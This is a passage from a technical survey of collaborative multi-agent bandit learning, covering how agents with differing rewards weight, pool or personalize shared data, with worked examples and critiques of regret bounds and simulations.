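PF-UCB, Shi and colleagues' algorithm for the mixed reward, eliminates arms in phases. Each agent keeps its own list of arms that could still be its best, and an arm is "globally active" while it is on at least one list. Phase p has a length f(p) and runs as follows:

1. In global exploration, every agent plays every globally active arm (1 − α)f(p) times, even if the arm is no longer on its own list.
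2. In local exploration, each agent plays each arm on its own list another Mαf(p) times.
3. Each agent sends its average rewards to the server. Agents with short lists finish early, and until the server replies they exploit, playing the arm that looked best after the previous phase.
4. The server sends back the group averages. Each agent works out its mixed estimates and drops every arm that is at least $2B_p$ below the leader.

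An agent with only one arm left plays that arm from then on, but still takes part in global exploration until every agent has decided.

The lengths of the two kinds of exploration match the weights. With three agents, α = 0.3 and f(p) = 100, an agent plays each arm on its list 70 + 90 = 160 times. It can count on 70 plays from each of the others. The ratio of 160 to 70 is also the ratio of β to γ. In general, if F is the sum of f over all phases so far, an agent has MβF plays of its own and at least MγF from each other agent. The variance of its mixed estimate is then at most

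$$\frac{\beta^2}{M\beta F} + (M-1)\frac{\gamma^2}{M\gamma F} = \frac{\beta+(M-1)\gamma}{MF} = \frac{1}{MF}$$

because the weights add up to 1. This is why the allowance for error, $B_p = \sqrt{4\ln T/(MF)}$, has the same form for every α.

Shi and colleagues recommend doubling f(p) in each phase, and they give a regret bound of order

$$\sum_m\sum_{k\ne k^*_m}\left[\frac{\alpha}{\Delta'_{k,m}} + \frac{\gamma\,\Delta'_{k,m}}{(\Delta'_k)^2}\right]\ln T$$

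The part with α comes from local exploration, which each agent stops when it drops the arm. The part with γ comes from global exploration, which continues until the last agent has dropped the arm. The agent with the hardest decision therefore determines how long all the agents explore. At α = 0.3, agents 1 and 2 rule out B for themselves long before agent 3 can, but they have to keep playing it until agent 3 rules it out too.

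Waiting for the slowest agent adds little regret, because the agents exploit while they wait and are increasingly likely to have the right arm. They also need little communication. With doubling phases, the number of messages doesn't grow with T, and in a simulation over a million rounds the agents communicated between 56 and 104 times, depending on α.

That simulation had four agents and nine arms. Each agent had one arm that gave it a reward of 1 and the others nothing, and a compromise arm that gave it 0.9 and the others between 0.3 and 0.4. The ninth arm gave everyone 0.5 and was the global best arm. PF-UCB converged to the right arms across the values of α tested. The test is less varied than it sounds, because each agent's compromise arm is the right choice for any α between about 0.09 and 0.68, so two of the values tested, 0.2 and 0.5, call for the same behaviour. The compromise also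 involves unusually small losses, 0.1 of each agent's own reward and at most 0.04 in group-average reward.

Shi and colleagues also used the MovieLens ratings from Shi and Shen's test. They randomly divided the users into 10 groups, which served as agents, and the films into 40 groups, which served as arms. As α rose from 0 to 1, the agents' own rewards rose gradually and the group-average reward fell. Some agents' mixed rewards had gaps of only about 0.0001, and at α = 0.1 the algorithm hadn't fully converged by the end of the run. Random groups of users have similar tastes on average, so the test shows little about how much α would matter to people who disagree.

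PF-UCB also gives every agent the same amount of global exploration for an arm, although playing that arm may add much more regret for one agent than for another. Shi and colleagues tried a variant that gives less exploration to agents with larger gaps. It had lower regret in a simulation with α = 0.5, but they could not prove that it is better in general.

### A weight for every pair of agents

The number α treats all other agents alike. But agent 1 might want to give weight to agent 2, whose rewards are the same as its own, and none to agent 3. Réda, Vakili and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near-Optimal Collaborative Learning in Bandits*, allow this by replacing α with a table of weights. The mixed reward becomes

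$$\mu'_{k,m} = \sum_n w_{n,m}\,\mu_{k,n}$$

where $w_{n,m}$ is the weight of agent n's reward in agent m's objective. Each agent's weights add up to 1, and everyone knows the whole table of weights from the start. The earlier model is the special case with β for an agent's own reward and γ for all the others.

Réda and colleagues mainly study a different goal from low regret. Every agent must identify its best arm, the probability that any of them is wrong must be at most δ, and the group should use as few plays as possible. They prove that the expected total number of plays is at least $T^*\ln(1/2.4\delta)$, again for Gaussian rewards of variance 1. The constant $T^*$ is the solution of an allocation problem. If $t_{k,n}$ stands for the plays of arm k by agent n, agent m's estimate of the arm's mixed reward has variance $V_{k,m} = \sum_n w_{n,m}^2/t_{k,n}$. The problem is to minimize the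 sum of all the $t_{k,n}$ subject to

$$V_{k,m} + V_{k^*_m,m} \;\le\; \tfrac12\,(\Delta'_{k,m})^2$$

for every agent m and every arm k other than its best. The left side is the variance of the estimated difference between arm k and the agent's best arm. One play can reduce this variance for several agents at once, and the cheapest plan takes advantage of that. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

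Their example has two agents and two arms. Arm 1 gives agent 1 a mean reward of 0.9 and agent 2 a mean reward of 0.8, while arm 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Each agent weights its own reward by 0.53 and the other's by 0.47. The constant $T^*$ is then about 28, compared with about 101 if each agent works alone.

Most of the saving comes from agent 2. Working alone, it has to detect a gap of 0.3, which accounts for 89 of the 101. When it mixes in agent 1's rewards, its gap grows to 0.54. So the agents save plays partly by pooling data and partly because agent 2 is now looking for the best arm under the mixed rewards, which is easier to identify. Here that arm is also best under agent 2's own rewards, because arm 1 is best for both agents. If agent 2's rewards were 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.8 from arm 2, the same weights would still lead it to choose arm 1, and it would lose 0.3 of its own reward per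 round.

The allocation problem depends on the gaps, which nobody knows at the start. Réda and colleagues' algorithm, W-CPE-BAI, first assumes that every gap is 1. In each phase, the server solves a simplified allocation problem with the assumed gaps and tells each agent how many more times to play each arm. The agents report their averages, and for each agent the server drops the arms that are clearly worse. It then halves the assumed gaps of the remaining arms and starts the next phase.

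If $\Delta'_{\min}$ is the smallest gap for any agent, the algorithm needs at most about $\log_2(8/\Delta'_{\min})$ phases, which is ten in the three-agent example with α = 0.3. When δ is small, the number of plays is within a factor of $32\log_2(8/\Delta'_{\min})$ of the minimum. In simulations with the α weights, W-CPE-BAI needed about as many plays as a version of PF-UCB adapted to the same goal, and fewer when α was below 0.5. It needed fewer rounds of communication at every α.

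### How low regret can go

To minimize regret, what matters is how much reward each play loses. Réda and colleagues prove that regret is at least about $c^*\ln T$, where $c^*$ is the solution of a second allocation problem:

$$\text{minimize}\;\sum_m\sum_{k\neq k^*_m} c_{k,m}\,\Delta'_{k,m}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n:\,k^*_n\ne k}\frac{1}{c_{k,n}}\left(\frac{w_{n,m}}{\Delta'_{k,m}}\right)^2 \le \frac12\;\text{ for all } k, m$$

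Here agent m plays arm k about $c_{k,m}\ln T$ times. The constraint leaves out agents for whom k is the best arm, because they play it almost all the time without loss. If k is agent m's best arm, $\Delta'_{k,m}$ is the gap between k and the second-best arm.

With the α weights, these constraints include the condition that Shi and colleagues conjectured in 2021. This settles the conjecture for Gaussian rewards of variance 1. As originally stated, the conjecture also covers other reward distributions, such as the rewards of 0 or 1 in the three-agent example, but the proof does not extend to those.

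The new lower bound also accounts for exploration that an agent must do for others, which the published bound for PF-UCB leaves out. At α = 0.3, A is the best arm for agents 1 and 2, but its lead over C is only 0.013. They can't be sure of that lead without a precise estimate of agent 3's reward from A. With noise of variance 1, agent 3 would need only about 11 ln T plays to rule A out for itself if it knew the others' rewards, but it has to play A about 610 ln T times for agents 1 and 2.

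PF-UCB makes agent 3 keep playing A, because A stays on the other agents' lists until they have eliminated C. But the definition of $\Delta'_k$ in the regret bound ignores agents for whom k is the best arm. As α falls towards 0.25, A's lead over C shrinks to zero. Agent 3's loss grows with the inverse square of that lead, while the published bound grows only with its inverse, so the bound can't be right close to the threshold. Including the lead of each agent's best arm over its second-best in the definition of $\Delta'_k$ would fix the bound.

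Réda and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could match their lower bound on regret. W-CPE-BAI needs few plays to find a plan, but those plays may each incur high regret, and the standard analysis gives a bound that is too high by a factor of about $1/\Delta'_{\min}$. In the example with α = 0.3, this factor is 75.

Shidani and Vakili (2023), in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Collaborative Learning in Bandits*, closed the gap with the algorithm CExp². Every agent first plays every arm $\sqrt{\ln T}$ times, rounded up, and the agents share their averages. From these they estimate the gaps, solve the allocation problem for regret, carry out the resulting plan and share their averages again. If the remaining errors are small compared with the estimated gaps, each agent plays its apparent best arm for the rest of the run. Otherwise, the group discards its data and switches to a slower method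 that still has logarithmic regret.

For large enough T, the regret is of order $c^*\ln T$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The agents communicate exactly twice with probability at least 1 − 1/ln T. Shidani and Vakili also say the 2021 conjecture is confirmed.

The condition that T be "large enough" is severe. For T = 10,000, the initial exploration consists of four plays per arm, too few to estimate a gap of 0.2 usefully. CExp² also rounds up any estimated gap below 1/ln ln T, which is 0.45 for this T. The proof requires 1/ln ln T to be at most half the smallest gap, so even at α = 1, where the smallest gap in the three-agent example is 0.2, T would need more than 9,500 digits. The theorem describes how regret grows in the long run, but it gives no reason to prefer CExp² to PF-UCB over any realistic number of rounds.

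### Who sets the weights

All these results take the weights as given. Shi and colleagues leave α to be set to suit the application, while Réda and colleagues, like Shidani and Vakili, assume a fixed, known table of weights. Arabzadeh, Grant and Leslie (2024), in *Federated X-armed Bandit with Flexible Personalisation*, extend the α model to continuous options and consider the practitioner's ability to choose α an advantage. In their simulations, as in the MovieLens test, a higher α raises the agents' own rewards and lowers the group average. Such results show a practitioner the available trade-offs, but not which one to choose.

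In Salgia and colleagues' model, each agent can choose its own α. But an agent that cares only about its own reward, and has time to learn it, has no reason to choose an α below 1. The other agents would still need its data, and the model includes no incentive for it to explore for them. The regret bounds assume that every agent follows the algorithm.

The weights are hard to set partly because they can represent two things: how much an agent ought to care about the others' rewards, or how useful the others' data are to an agent that cares only about itself. Data about the arms cannot settle the first. Réda and colleagues have the second in mind when they discuss clinical trials, in which each team wants the best treatment for its own patients. They suggest giving equal weight to all teams with similar patients, or setting the weights by how similar the patients' biomarkers are. This works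 if each team's best arm in mixed reward is also its local best arm. Whether the weights meet that condition is a matter of fact, but checking it takes some of the data that the weights were meant to save, so it would help to learn them along the way.

Agents can sometimes share data without sharing goals. *Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the environment. The agents have different rewards, but their environments respond to actions in the same way. They share what they learn about these responses, and each pursues only its own reward. With M agents, the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret falls by a factor of M, however much the rewards differ. The method needs no mixing weight, but it relies on the agents having something in common to learn. The three-agent table has no such common structure,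 so agent 3 learns nothing about its own reward from agent 1's experience of A.

When agents do affect each other, the weights change both how they behave while learning and the behavior they settle on. Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, study two players who choose between an arm with a known success rate and a risky one. Each player sees the other's choices but not the other's rewards, and values its own total reward plus λ times the other's. A single player tries the risky arm as long as the known success rate is below some threshold. Competing players (λ = −1) have a lower threshold, since each can copy what the other discovers. Cooperating players (λ = 1) still explore at some known success rates where a single player would not.

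Similarly, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that two agents in a game about cleaning a shared river contributed more as the experimenters lowered the weight on the agents' own rewards from 0.9 to 0.1.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, offer a rule for choosing β. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so s corresponds to β. The self-interest level is the largest s at which the agents still reach the best total reward for the group. To estimate it, the researchers first train the agents to be selfish, then lower s in steps until the agents cooperate.

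In one game, seven agents harvest apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left, and never grow back once a patch is empty. The average total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the self-interest level lies between these values. This corresponds to an α of roughly 0.17 to 0.22 in the mixed reward. For a version of the river-cleaning game, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29. These estimates come from only five training runs per game, and they depend on the starting point. Agents that had trained alone, and had not learned to compete, also cooperated at a slightly higher s. An earlier paper, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), studies simpler games but computes more flexible transfers, in which agents can give different shares to different partners.

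Using the self-interest level means choosing a group objective instead of a weight. Willis and colleagues use the sum of the rewards that the agents actually receive. By that standard, the three-agent example has no dilemma if each agent picks its own arm, because the total is highest when each plays its local best arm. The agents can therefore keep all of their own rewards. If the group's objective is instead the average reward that each chosen arm would give to everyone, all the agents have to play C, and α can be at most 0.25.

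## When another agent's data help and when they mislead

An agent that doesn't care about other agents' rewards can still benefit from their data. If two clinics' patients respond to a treatment the same way, each clinic learns as much from the other's cases as from its own, but if they respond differently, using the other's cases can make a clinic's estimate worse. Réda and colleagues handled this with a table of weights that every agent knows in advance, but agents often don't know at the start how similar they are.

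### Two agents and one arm

Suppose that two agents have each played the same arm n times. A single reward has variance $\sigma^2$, and the arm's true means for the two agents are $\delta$ apart. If agent 1 estimates its own mean from its own data alone, the expected squared error is $s = \sigma^2/n$. If it averages both agents' data, the noise contributes only s/2, because there are twice as many observations. But the estimate is now off by $\delta/2$ on average, which adds $\delta^2/4$. Equal pooling therefore helps only if

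$$\frac{s}{2}+\frac{\delta^2}{4} < s, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta^2 < \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

Agent 1 can also give the other agent's average a weight w that differs from one half. The error is then $(1-w)^2s + w^2(s+\delta^2)$, which is smallest at

$$w = \frac{s}{\delta^2+2s}$$

With n = 50 and $\sigma^2$ = 0.25, the largest variance a reward between 0 and 1 can have, s is 0.005, and equal pooling helps when $\delta$ is below 0.1.

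| δ | Error, own data only | Error, equal pooling | Best weight on the other agent | Error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0031 | 0.40 | 0.0030 |
| 0.3 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.05 | 0.0048 |

At $\delta$ = 0.05, equal pooling is almost as good as the best weight. At $\delta$ = 0.3, an agent's error is five times as large with equal pooling as with its own data alone, and only 5% smaller with the best weight.

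The answer also changes as data accumulate, because more plays reduce the noise but not the bias. With $\delta$ = 0.05, equal pooling stops helping once each agent has 200 plays. With $\delta$ = 0.3, it stops after five. (Agents with unequal amounts of data also gain unequally.)

The best weight never does harm, but the agent needs to know $\delta$ to calculate it. It could estimate $\delta$ from the difference between the two averages, which has variance $2s$. At the threshold where equal pooling stops helping, $\delta^2$ also equals $2s$, so the true difference is one standard error of this estimate, and the data are too noisy to show which side of the threshold the agents are on.

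More accurate estimates can also lead to worse choices. Suppose agent 1's means for two arms, X and Y, are 0.52 and 0.50, while agent 2's are 0.47 and 0.50. After each agent has played each arm 50 times, pooling lowers the squared error of agent 1's estimates for both arms. But agent 1 picks X, its better arm, with probability 58% if it uses its own data and 47% if it pools. The pooled mean for X is 0.495, just below Y's, so more pooled data make agent 1 more likely to pick Y. With 5,000 plays of each arm instead of 50, agent 1 picks X with probability 98% if it uses its own data and 24% if it pools.

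In the three-agent reward table, the differences are much larger. If agent 1 gives agent 3's data on A a weight of more than 0.25, its estimate of A falls below 0.6 and it switches to C. But C gives both agents the same reward, so agent 3's data on C are as good as agent 1's own. An agent may therefore need a different weight for each arm.

### A known limit on the differences

*Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) considers robots that play cognitive training games with people who have dementia. Each robot learns which activities engage its own partner, and the partners' preferences are similar but not identical. For every arm, the mean rewards of any two agents differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the agents know $\varepsilon$.

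In their algorithm, RobustAgg, each agent estimates an arm's mean by giving weight w to the other agents' combined average and 1 − w to its own. If it has played the arm n times and the others have played it m times in total, its allowance for error is

$$c\sqrt{\ln T\left[\frac{(1-w)^2}{n}+\frac{w^2}{m}\right]} + w\varepsilon$$

The square root covers the noise, and $w\varepsilon$ covers the largest possible bias. In each round, the agent chooses the $w$ that makes the allowance smallest for each arm, then picks an arm as UCB1 does. The proofs use a constant $c$ of about 29, but Wang and colleagues found this too cautious in practice and used $\sqrt2$ in their simulations.

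Suppose $c = \sqrt2$, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $T = 100{,}000$, and 20 agents have each played an arm 50 times. An agent that uses only its own data needs an allowance of 0.68. Putting the best weight, about 0.9, on the others' data reduces the allowance to 0.29. But once an agent has played the arm about 1,000 times itself, the best weight is zero, no matter how much data the others have. Giving their data a little weight would then add more possible bias than it removes in noise.

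This makes pooling most useful for arms that are clearly bad for everyone. Wang and colleagues call an arm "subpar" if its gap is more than $5\varepsilon$ for at least one agent. That arm's mean and the best arm's mean each differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between agents, so its gap is more than $3\varepsilon$ for all of them. The agents can rule it out together, with a total regret of order $\ln T/\Delta_k^{\min} + M\Delta_k^{\min}$, where $\Delta_k^{\min}$ is the smallest gap of arm k for any agent. If they learned separately, the total would be up to M times as large. For the other arms, RobustAgg's regret is of the same order as that of separate learners, so pooling increases regret by at most a constant factor.

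No gap can exceed 1, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.2 for any arm to be subpar. In the three-agent table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 and the agents gain nothing. With only agents 1 and 2, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and arms B and C are both subpar.

A better algorithm couldn't remove this limitation. Suppose that each of the two arms has the same mean for all M agents, and that the two means differ by a gap $\Delta$ of at most $\varepsilon/4$, but the agents know only the limit $\varepsilon$. As far as each agent knows, the arm that is worse for the others could be better for it, so it has to test that arm itself. Wang and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T on every problem with this $\varepsilon$ has a total regret of order $M\ln T/\Delta$ here, the same order as without communication.

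If the agents don't know $\varepsilon$, an algorithm that is safe on all problems can't do much better than separate learning in the long run on any problem whose means all lie between 15/32 and 17/32, even if the agents are identical. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for unknown $\varepsilon$ runs several copies of RobustAgg with different values of $\varepsilon$ and learns which copy to follow. Its worst-case guarantee is better than that of separate learners when nearly all arms are subpar, but worse by a factor of $\sqrt K$ when none are.

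In a simulation with 20 agents, ten arms and $\varepsilon$ = 0.15, RobustAgg had lower regret than separate UCB learners when six or eight arms were subpar, and about the same regret when none were. Agents who treated all data as their own had regret that grew almost in proportion to T, even when eight arms were subpar. The subpar arms in this test were very bad. For the first agent, their means were below 0.2, while the best arm had a mean of at least 0.8. An agent can rule out such arms on its own with few pulls. Others' data help least with arms that are only slightly worse than the best, which cause most of a single learner's regret.

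### Groups with the same rewards

Sometimes agents fall into groups whose members have identical rewards, but they don't know who belongs to which group. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chawla, Vial and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of restaurant reviews. One pizzeria may make the best deep-dish pizza and another the best Neapolitan. If a reviewer recommends a pizzeria without mentioning the style, the advice helps readers who share the reviewer's taste and misleads the rest.

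The agents exchange recommendations instead of rewards. Each agent has a small permanent set of arms and two places for other arms. It runs a UCB rule on these for one phase, then asks a random agent which arm that agent has been playing most. In the next phase it chooses among its permanent set, its own most-played arm and the recommended one. The phases get longer, so the recommendations become more reliable.

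An agent judges every recommended arm by its own rewards. Bad advice can therefore waste plays, but it can't bias an estimate. For M agents in G groups of similar size, Chawla and colleagues prove that each agent's regret is of order

$$\left(\frac{GK}{M}+G\right)\frac{\ln T}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in the agent's own problem. The term GK/M is the agent's share of the exploration if its group divides the K arms among its members. The term G comes from testing other groups' favourite arms, which keep arriving as recommendations. With 25 agents, five groups and 20 arms, the bracket is 4 + 5 = 9, while an agent learning alone would have 20 in its place.

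The agents could try to block anyone who gives them bad advice, as in methods for networks with malicious members. According to Chawla and colleagues' comparison, the bracket would then be 24 in this example, which is worse than learning alone. They also prove that, on some problems, agents who don't know their peers can't avoid the extra testing. If each agent knows r − 1 members of its group, they can share the testing, and the term G falls to G/r.

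The guarantee requires at least one agent in each group to have the group's best arm in its permanent set. If each of the 25 agents draws four different arms at random, a group of five has a 33% chance of missing its best arm. For equal groups and a 95% chance that no group misses its best arm, a formula from Chawla and colleagues gives 19 of the 20 arms per agent, which leaves almost no exploration to share. With 500 agents in the same five groups, one arm each is enough.

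In simulations with 25 and 36 agents, the method had lower regret than separate learning, and agents who knew all the other members of their group did better still. The simulations don't show how much it helps to know only a few.

### Correcting for sensitivity

Agents can also report different rewards because their instruments differ. *Combining Diverse Information for Coordinated Action* (Gordon, Rolf and Tambe, 2024) models rangers who search different parts of a park for animal traps. Area k contains a trap with unknown probability $\mu_k$, and if it does, agent m finds the trap with known probability $v_m$, the agent's sensitivity. Agent m's mean reward from area k is therefore $v_m\mu_k$. All agents rank the areas in the same order, so each agent's data are relevant to everyone once the agents correct for sensitivity.

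The obvious correction is to divide each reward by the agent's sensitivity and then take a plain average. This removes the bias, but it also magnifies the noise from insensitive agents. Gordon and colleagues instead look for the weights that give the narrowest error allowance without introducing any bias. Their algorithm, Min-Width, estimates

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{\sum_m v_m\,(\text{total reward of agent } m \text{ from arm } k)}{\sum_m v_m^2\, n_{k,m}}$$

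where $n_{k,m}$ is the number of times agent m has played the arm. A play by an agent with sensitivity v counts as $v^2$ plays by a perfect one.

Suppose that two agents with sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.3 have each played an arm 50 times. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, combining their data with Min-Width's weights makes the error allowance about 5% narrower than using the sensitive agent's data alone, while combining them with plain rescaling makes it 58% wider. Other agents' data can therefore widen the error allowance even when they introduce no bias.

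A central planner uses these estimates to maximize the total reward, with at most one agent on each arm. It sends the most sensitive agent to the arm with the highest index, the second most sensitive to the arm with the second highest, and so on. Gordon and colleagues simulated the allocation of Covid tests to floors of a college dormitory, using two kinds of test, one detecting 80% of infections and the other 95%. Min-Width had the lowest regret of the five methods they compared. It still had the lowest regret when the planner's sensitivities were slightly wrong, although one combination of errors raised its regret by 9.5%.

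In simulations with fewer agents than arms, Min-Width sometimes did worse than a simpler method that takes the lowest of the agents' separate indices for each arm. Min-Width's allowance must cover every way the plays could be split among the agents, and this can outweigh the benefit of the extra data. Its correction also depends on the agents ranking the arms alike. In the three-agent table, agent 1 gets far more from A than from B and agent 3 the reverse, so no choice of sensitivities could reconcile them.

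### How long pooling pays

In the two-agent example, pooling helps at first but later does harm. *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works out how long the benefit lasts in a model where learning about one option also gives information about others. Each option is a list of d numbers, such as the features of a film. An agent's mean reward from an option is a weighted sum of these numbers, whose weights describe the agent's tastes. The agents' tastes are random draws around an unknown average, with spread $\sigma_c$ in every direction.

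The lowest achievable regret depends on how many rounds T each agent has. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Huang and colleagues' results for the total over M agents are:

| Rounds per agent | Total regret |
|---|---|
| Well below $d/(M\sigma_c^2)$ | $d\sqrt{MT}$ |
| Between the two limits | $M\sigma_c\sqrt{d}\,T$ |
| Well above $d/\sigma_c^2$ | $dM\sqrt{T}$ |

In a short run, the agents do as well as one learner with $MT$ rounds, which reduces their total regret by a factor of $\sqrt M$ compared with learning alone. In an intermediate run, the group has learned the average tastes, but no agent has enough data to learn how its own tastes differ from them, so each agent loses roughly $\sigma_c\sqrt d$ per round. (The middle row rewrites the paper's formula to show the growth with $T$.) In a long run, sharing doesn't change the order of the regret. With ten agents, five features and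 a spread of 0.01, pooling gives its full benefit for up to about 5,000 rounds, and its advantage is gone after about 50,000.

Their algorithm, CP-PE, follows this pattern. The agents begin by eliminating options together, as if they all had the same tastes. Once the accuracy they are aiming for is finer than the differences between their tastes, they separate and each continues with its own data. Huang and colleagues assume the agents know how much their tastes vary, which they need to know to time the switch.

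Agents can also decide whom to learn from during training. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that most reduces its error. An agent uses another's gradient only if the difference between the two gradients is smaller than its own gradient. In the simplest case, where each agent estimates a single mean, an agent cooperates with another as long as the current estimate is further from the agent's own mean than the two agents' means are from each other.

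As an agent approaches its own solution, its gradient shrinks and fewer of the other agents qualify. For 20 agents with synthetic data, Philippenko and colleagues calculated which groups would be large enough to guarantee a given accuracy. Cooperation stopped being useful almost immediately when the agents were very different, but helped until the errors were tiny when they were very similar. At intermediate levels of similarity, the useful group shrank gradually until each agent was on its own. The rule compares exact gradients, but the agents have only noisy ones, so they face the same difficulty as the two agents trying to estimate $\delta$.

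### Mixing without choosing partners

Labbi, Mangold and Moulines (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA*, avoid selecting partners altogether. Their agents solve different systems of linear equations from noisy observations, a task that includes estimating a mean and predicting the long-run reward of a fixed policy. In each round of their method, PF-LSA, every agent works out a correction $g_m$ to its current estimate $\theta_m$, and a server averages the corrections. Each agent then updates its estimate to

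$$\theta_m - \eta\left[\beta g_m + (1-\beta)\bar g\right]$$

where $\bar g$ is the average correction, $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the weight on the agent's own correction.

If the agents' estimates settle, each agent reaches its own solution rather than the group average, even when $\beta$ is small, as long as it is above zero. This is because the agents average their corrections, not their estimates. Once the estimates have stopped moving, apart from noise, $\beta g_m + (1-\beta)\bar g$ is zero for every agent. Averaging this over the agents shows that $\bar g$ is zero, so $g_m$ must be zero too, which means that each agent is at its own solution.

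An agent's estimate can move away from the correct value before converging to it. Suppose the three agents use PF-LSA to estimate their mean rewards from A, which are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, with $\eta$ = 0.1, $\beta$ = 1/3 and no noise. All three start from an estimate of 0, which is already correct for agent 3. The other agents' corrections push agent 3's estimate up to about 0.21 after 16 rounds, and it falls back to 0.02 after 100 rounds. This happens because the agents' common error is multiplied by $1-\eta$ each round, while their individual deviations from it shrink more slowly, by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$.

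This difference in speed limits the benefit. With $\beta$ = 1/M, averaging reduces the effect of noise by a factor of about M, but the individual deviations take about M times as long to disappear. Labbi and colleagues guarantee the full M-fold saving in data only when the agents' solutions are very close together. For ten agents, a common initial squared error of 1 and a target of 0.01, the solutions' mean squared distance from their average must be at most about 0.016, which is hardly more than the target error.

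The agents can choose $\beta$ without knowing how much they differ, and they converge to their own solutions in any case. (When they differ a lot, the guarantee for a given accuracy requires a step size that depends on the differences.) This doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' result about unknown $\varepsilon$, because PF-LSA's agents only estimate and never have to decide which arm to explore.

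Labbi and colleagues tested PF-LSA with ten agents predicting long-run rewards in small simulated environments. A single shared model levelled off at a large error when the agents' rewards differed. PF-LSA kept improving and reached a low error in far fewer rounds than separate learners. It took steps five times as large as theirs, which was possible because averaging had reduced the noise.

### Sharing only what is common

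When agents know which part of their problem is the same, they can pool all their data about that part and keep the rest separate. *Exploration via Exploitation* studies agents that differ only in their rewards, such as vehicles with different destinations in one city. In the paper's algorithm, PF-UCBVI, a server counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. Each agent uses the combined counts to predict the outcomes of its actions, but calculates the value of those outcomes from its own rewards. Each agent also calculates its own exploration bonus, so it has no reason to explore places that don't matter to its goal.

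In terms of the two-agent rule, $\delta$ is zero for the environment's responses to actions, so the agents give each other's observations of those responses full weight. They don't need each other's reward data, because in this model each agent knows its own reward function from the start. The regret bound therefore doesn't depend on how much the rewards differ. Its main term, for the average regret per agent over E episodes of H steps, is of order $\sqrt{SKH^3E/M}$ for S states and K actions. A bandit has no state changes to learn about, so an agent that knew its rewards would have nothing left to learn.

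Different rewards can even help. A variant called PF-EFVI has no exploration bonus, and every agent does what looks best for itself. If the agents' rewards are varied enough, together they visit every part of the environment, and their regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The proof assumes that, at every step of an episode, each reachable state-action pair has at least a fixed probability $\lambda$ of being visited, averaged over the agents. With ten reachable states and five actions, $\lambda$ can't exceed 0.02. If the agents have similar rewards, they all go to the same places and may never discover something better elsewhere.

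### The cost of individual treatment

So far, each agent's ideal has been an estimate or model of its own. But making one for every agent takes computing time, memory and communication, and the gain may not justify them. *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık, 2026) measured this trade-off for image classifiers and for a model that detects abnormal heart recordings. The agents first trained a shared model. Each then had six options, from using it unchanged to retraining all of it on local data.

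They scored each option by its accuracy (macro-F1, which counts every class equally) minus a weight times its cost. For each agent, they rescaled the cost so that the cheapest option cost 0 and the most expensive cost 1. They then compared several simple policies with the best option for each agent, chosen after trying all six. The average losses, over weights on cost from 0 to 2, were:

| Policy | Loss relative to the best option for each agent |
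|---|---|
| Best single option for all agents | 6.5% |
| Shared model unchanged for all | 28.2% |
| Random option for each agent | 189.3% |
| Full retraining for all | 409.0% |

Choosing one good setting for all agents was therefore nearly as good as choosing one for each. Agents with the same setting can still have different models, so this doesn't mean that one model was nearly as good as many. If the best shared setting is to retrain the last layer, for instance, each agent still ends up with a different last layer. The best setting also varied with the data and the weight on cost, and Yüksel and colleagues found it by trying every setting.

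The figure for full retraining mostly reflects its cost. With a weight of 2 on cost, an agent that retrains everything scores −1 or lower, however accurate its model is. But cost doesn't fully explain the figure, since Ditto, an established method that trains a full personal model for each agent, lost 10.1% even when costs didn't count.

The experiments used only five rounds of shared training and three random seeds, and the costs were estimates instead of measurements on real devices. The 6.5% may also overstate what individual choices could gain in practice. Yüksel and colleagues picked each agent's best option using the same test results they used to score it, so some of those options will have ranked first by luck.

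## Who gains and who pays when agents pool what they learn

Two agents can both gain from pooling their data, but one may gain far more than the other. Suppose one agent has played an arm 90 times and another has played it 10 times. Each reward has variance 0.25, and the arm's true mean differs by 0.1 between the two agents. They weight their averages by sample count, so the first agent's average gets 90% of the weight.

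| | Squared error alone | Squared error after pooling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with 90 samples | 0.0028 | 0.0026 | 6% |
| Agent with 10 samples | 0.0250 | 0.0106 | 58% |

Pooling reduces the noise to 0.0025 for both agents. On average, the shared estimate is off by 0.01 for the large agent, which adds 0.0001 to its squared error, and by 0.09 for the small agent, which adds 0.0081.

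The large agent has so little to gain that it might seem likely to be the first to lose if the means were further apart. In fact both agents stop gaining at the same distance. If they have $n_1$ and $n_2$ samples, N in total, and their means are $\delta$ apart, pooling lowers the first agent's squared error by

$$\left(\frac{n_2}{N}\right)^2\left[\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)-\delta^2\right]$$

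and the second agent's by the same bracket times $(n_1/N)^2$. (With equal samples, the bracket gives the earlier rule for two agents.) Here the bracket is positive up to a distance of about 0.167. Below that distance the small agent always gains 81 times as much as the large one, and above it both lose. The two therefore never disagree about whether to pool, however unequally they benefit.

### Which groups hold together

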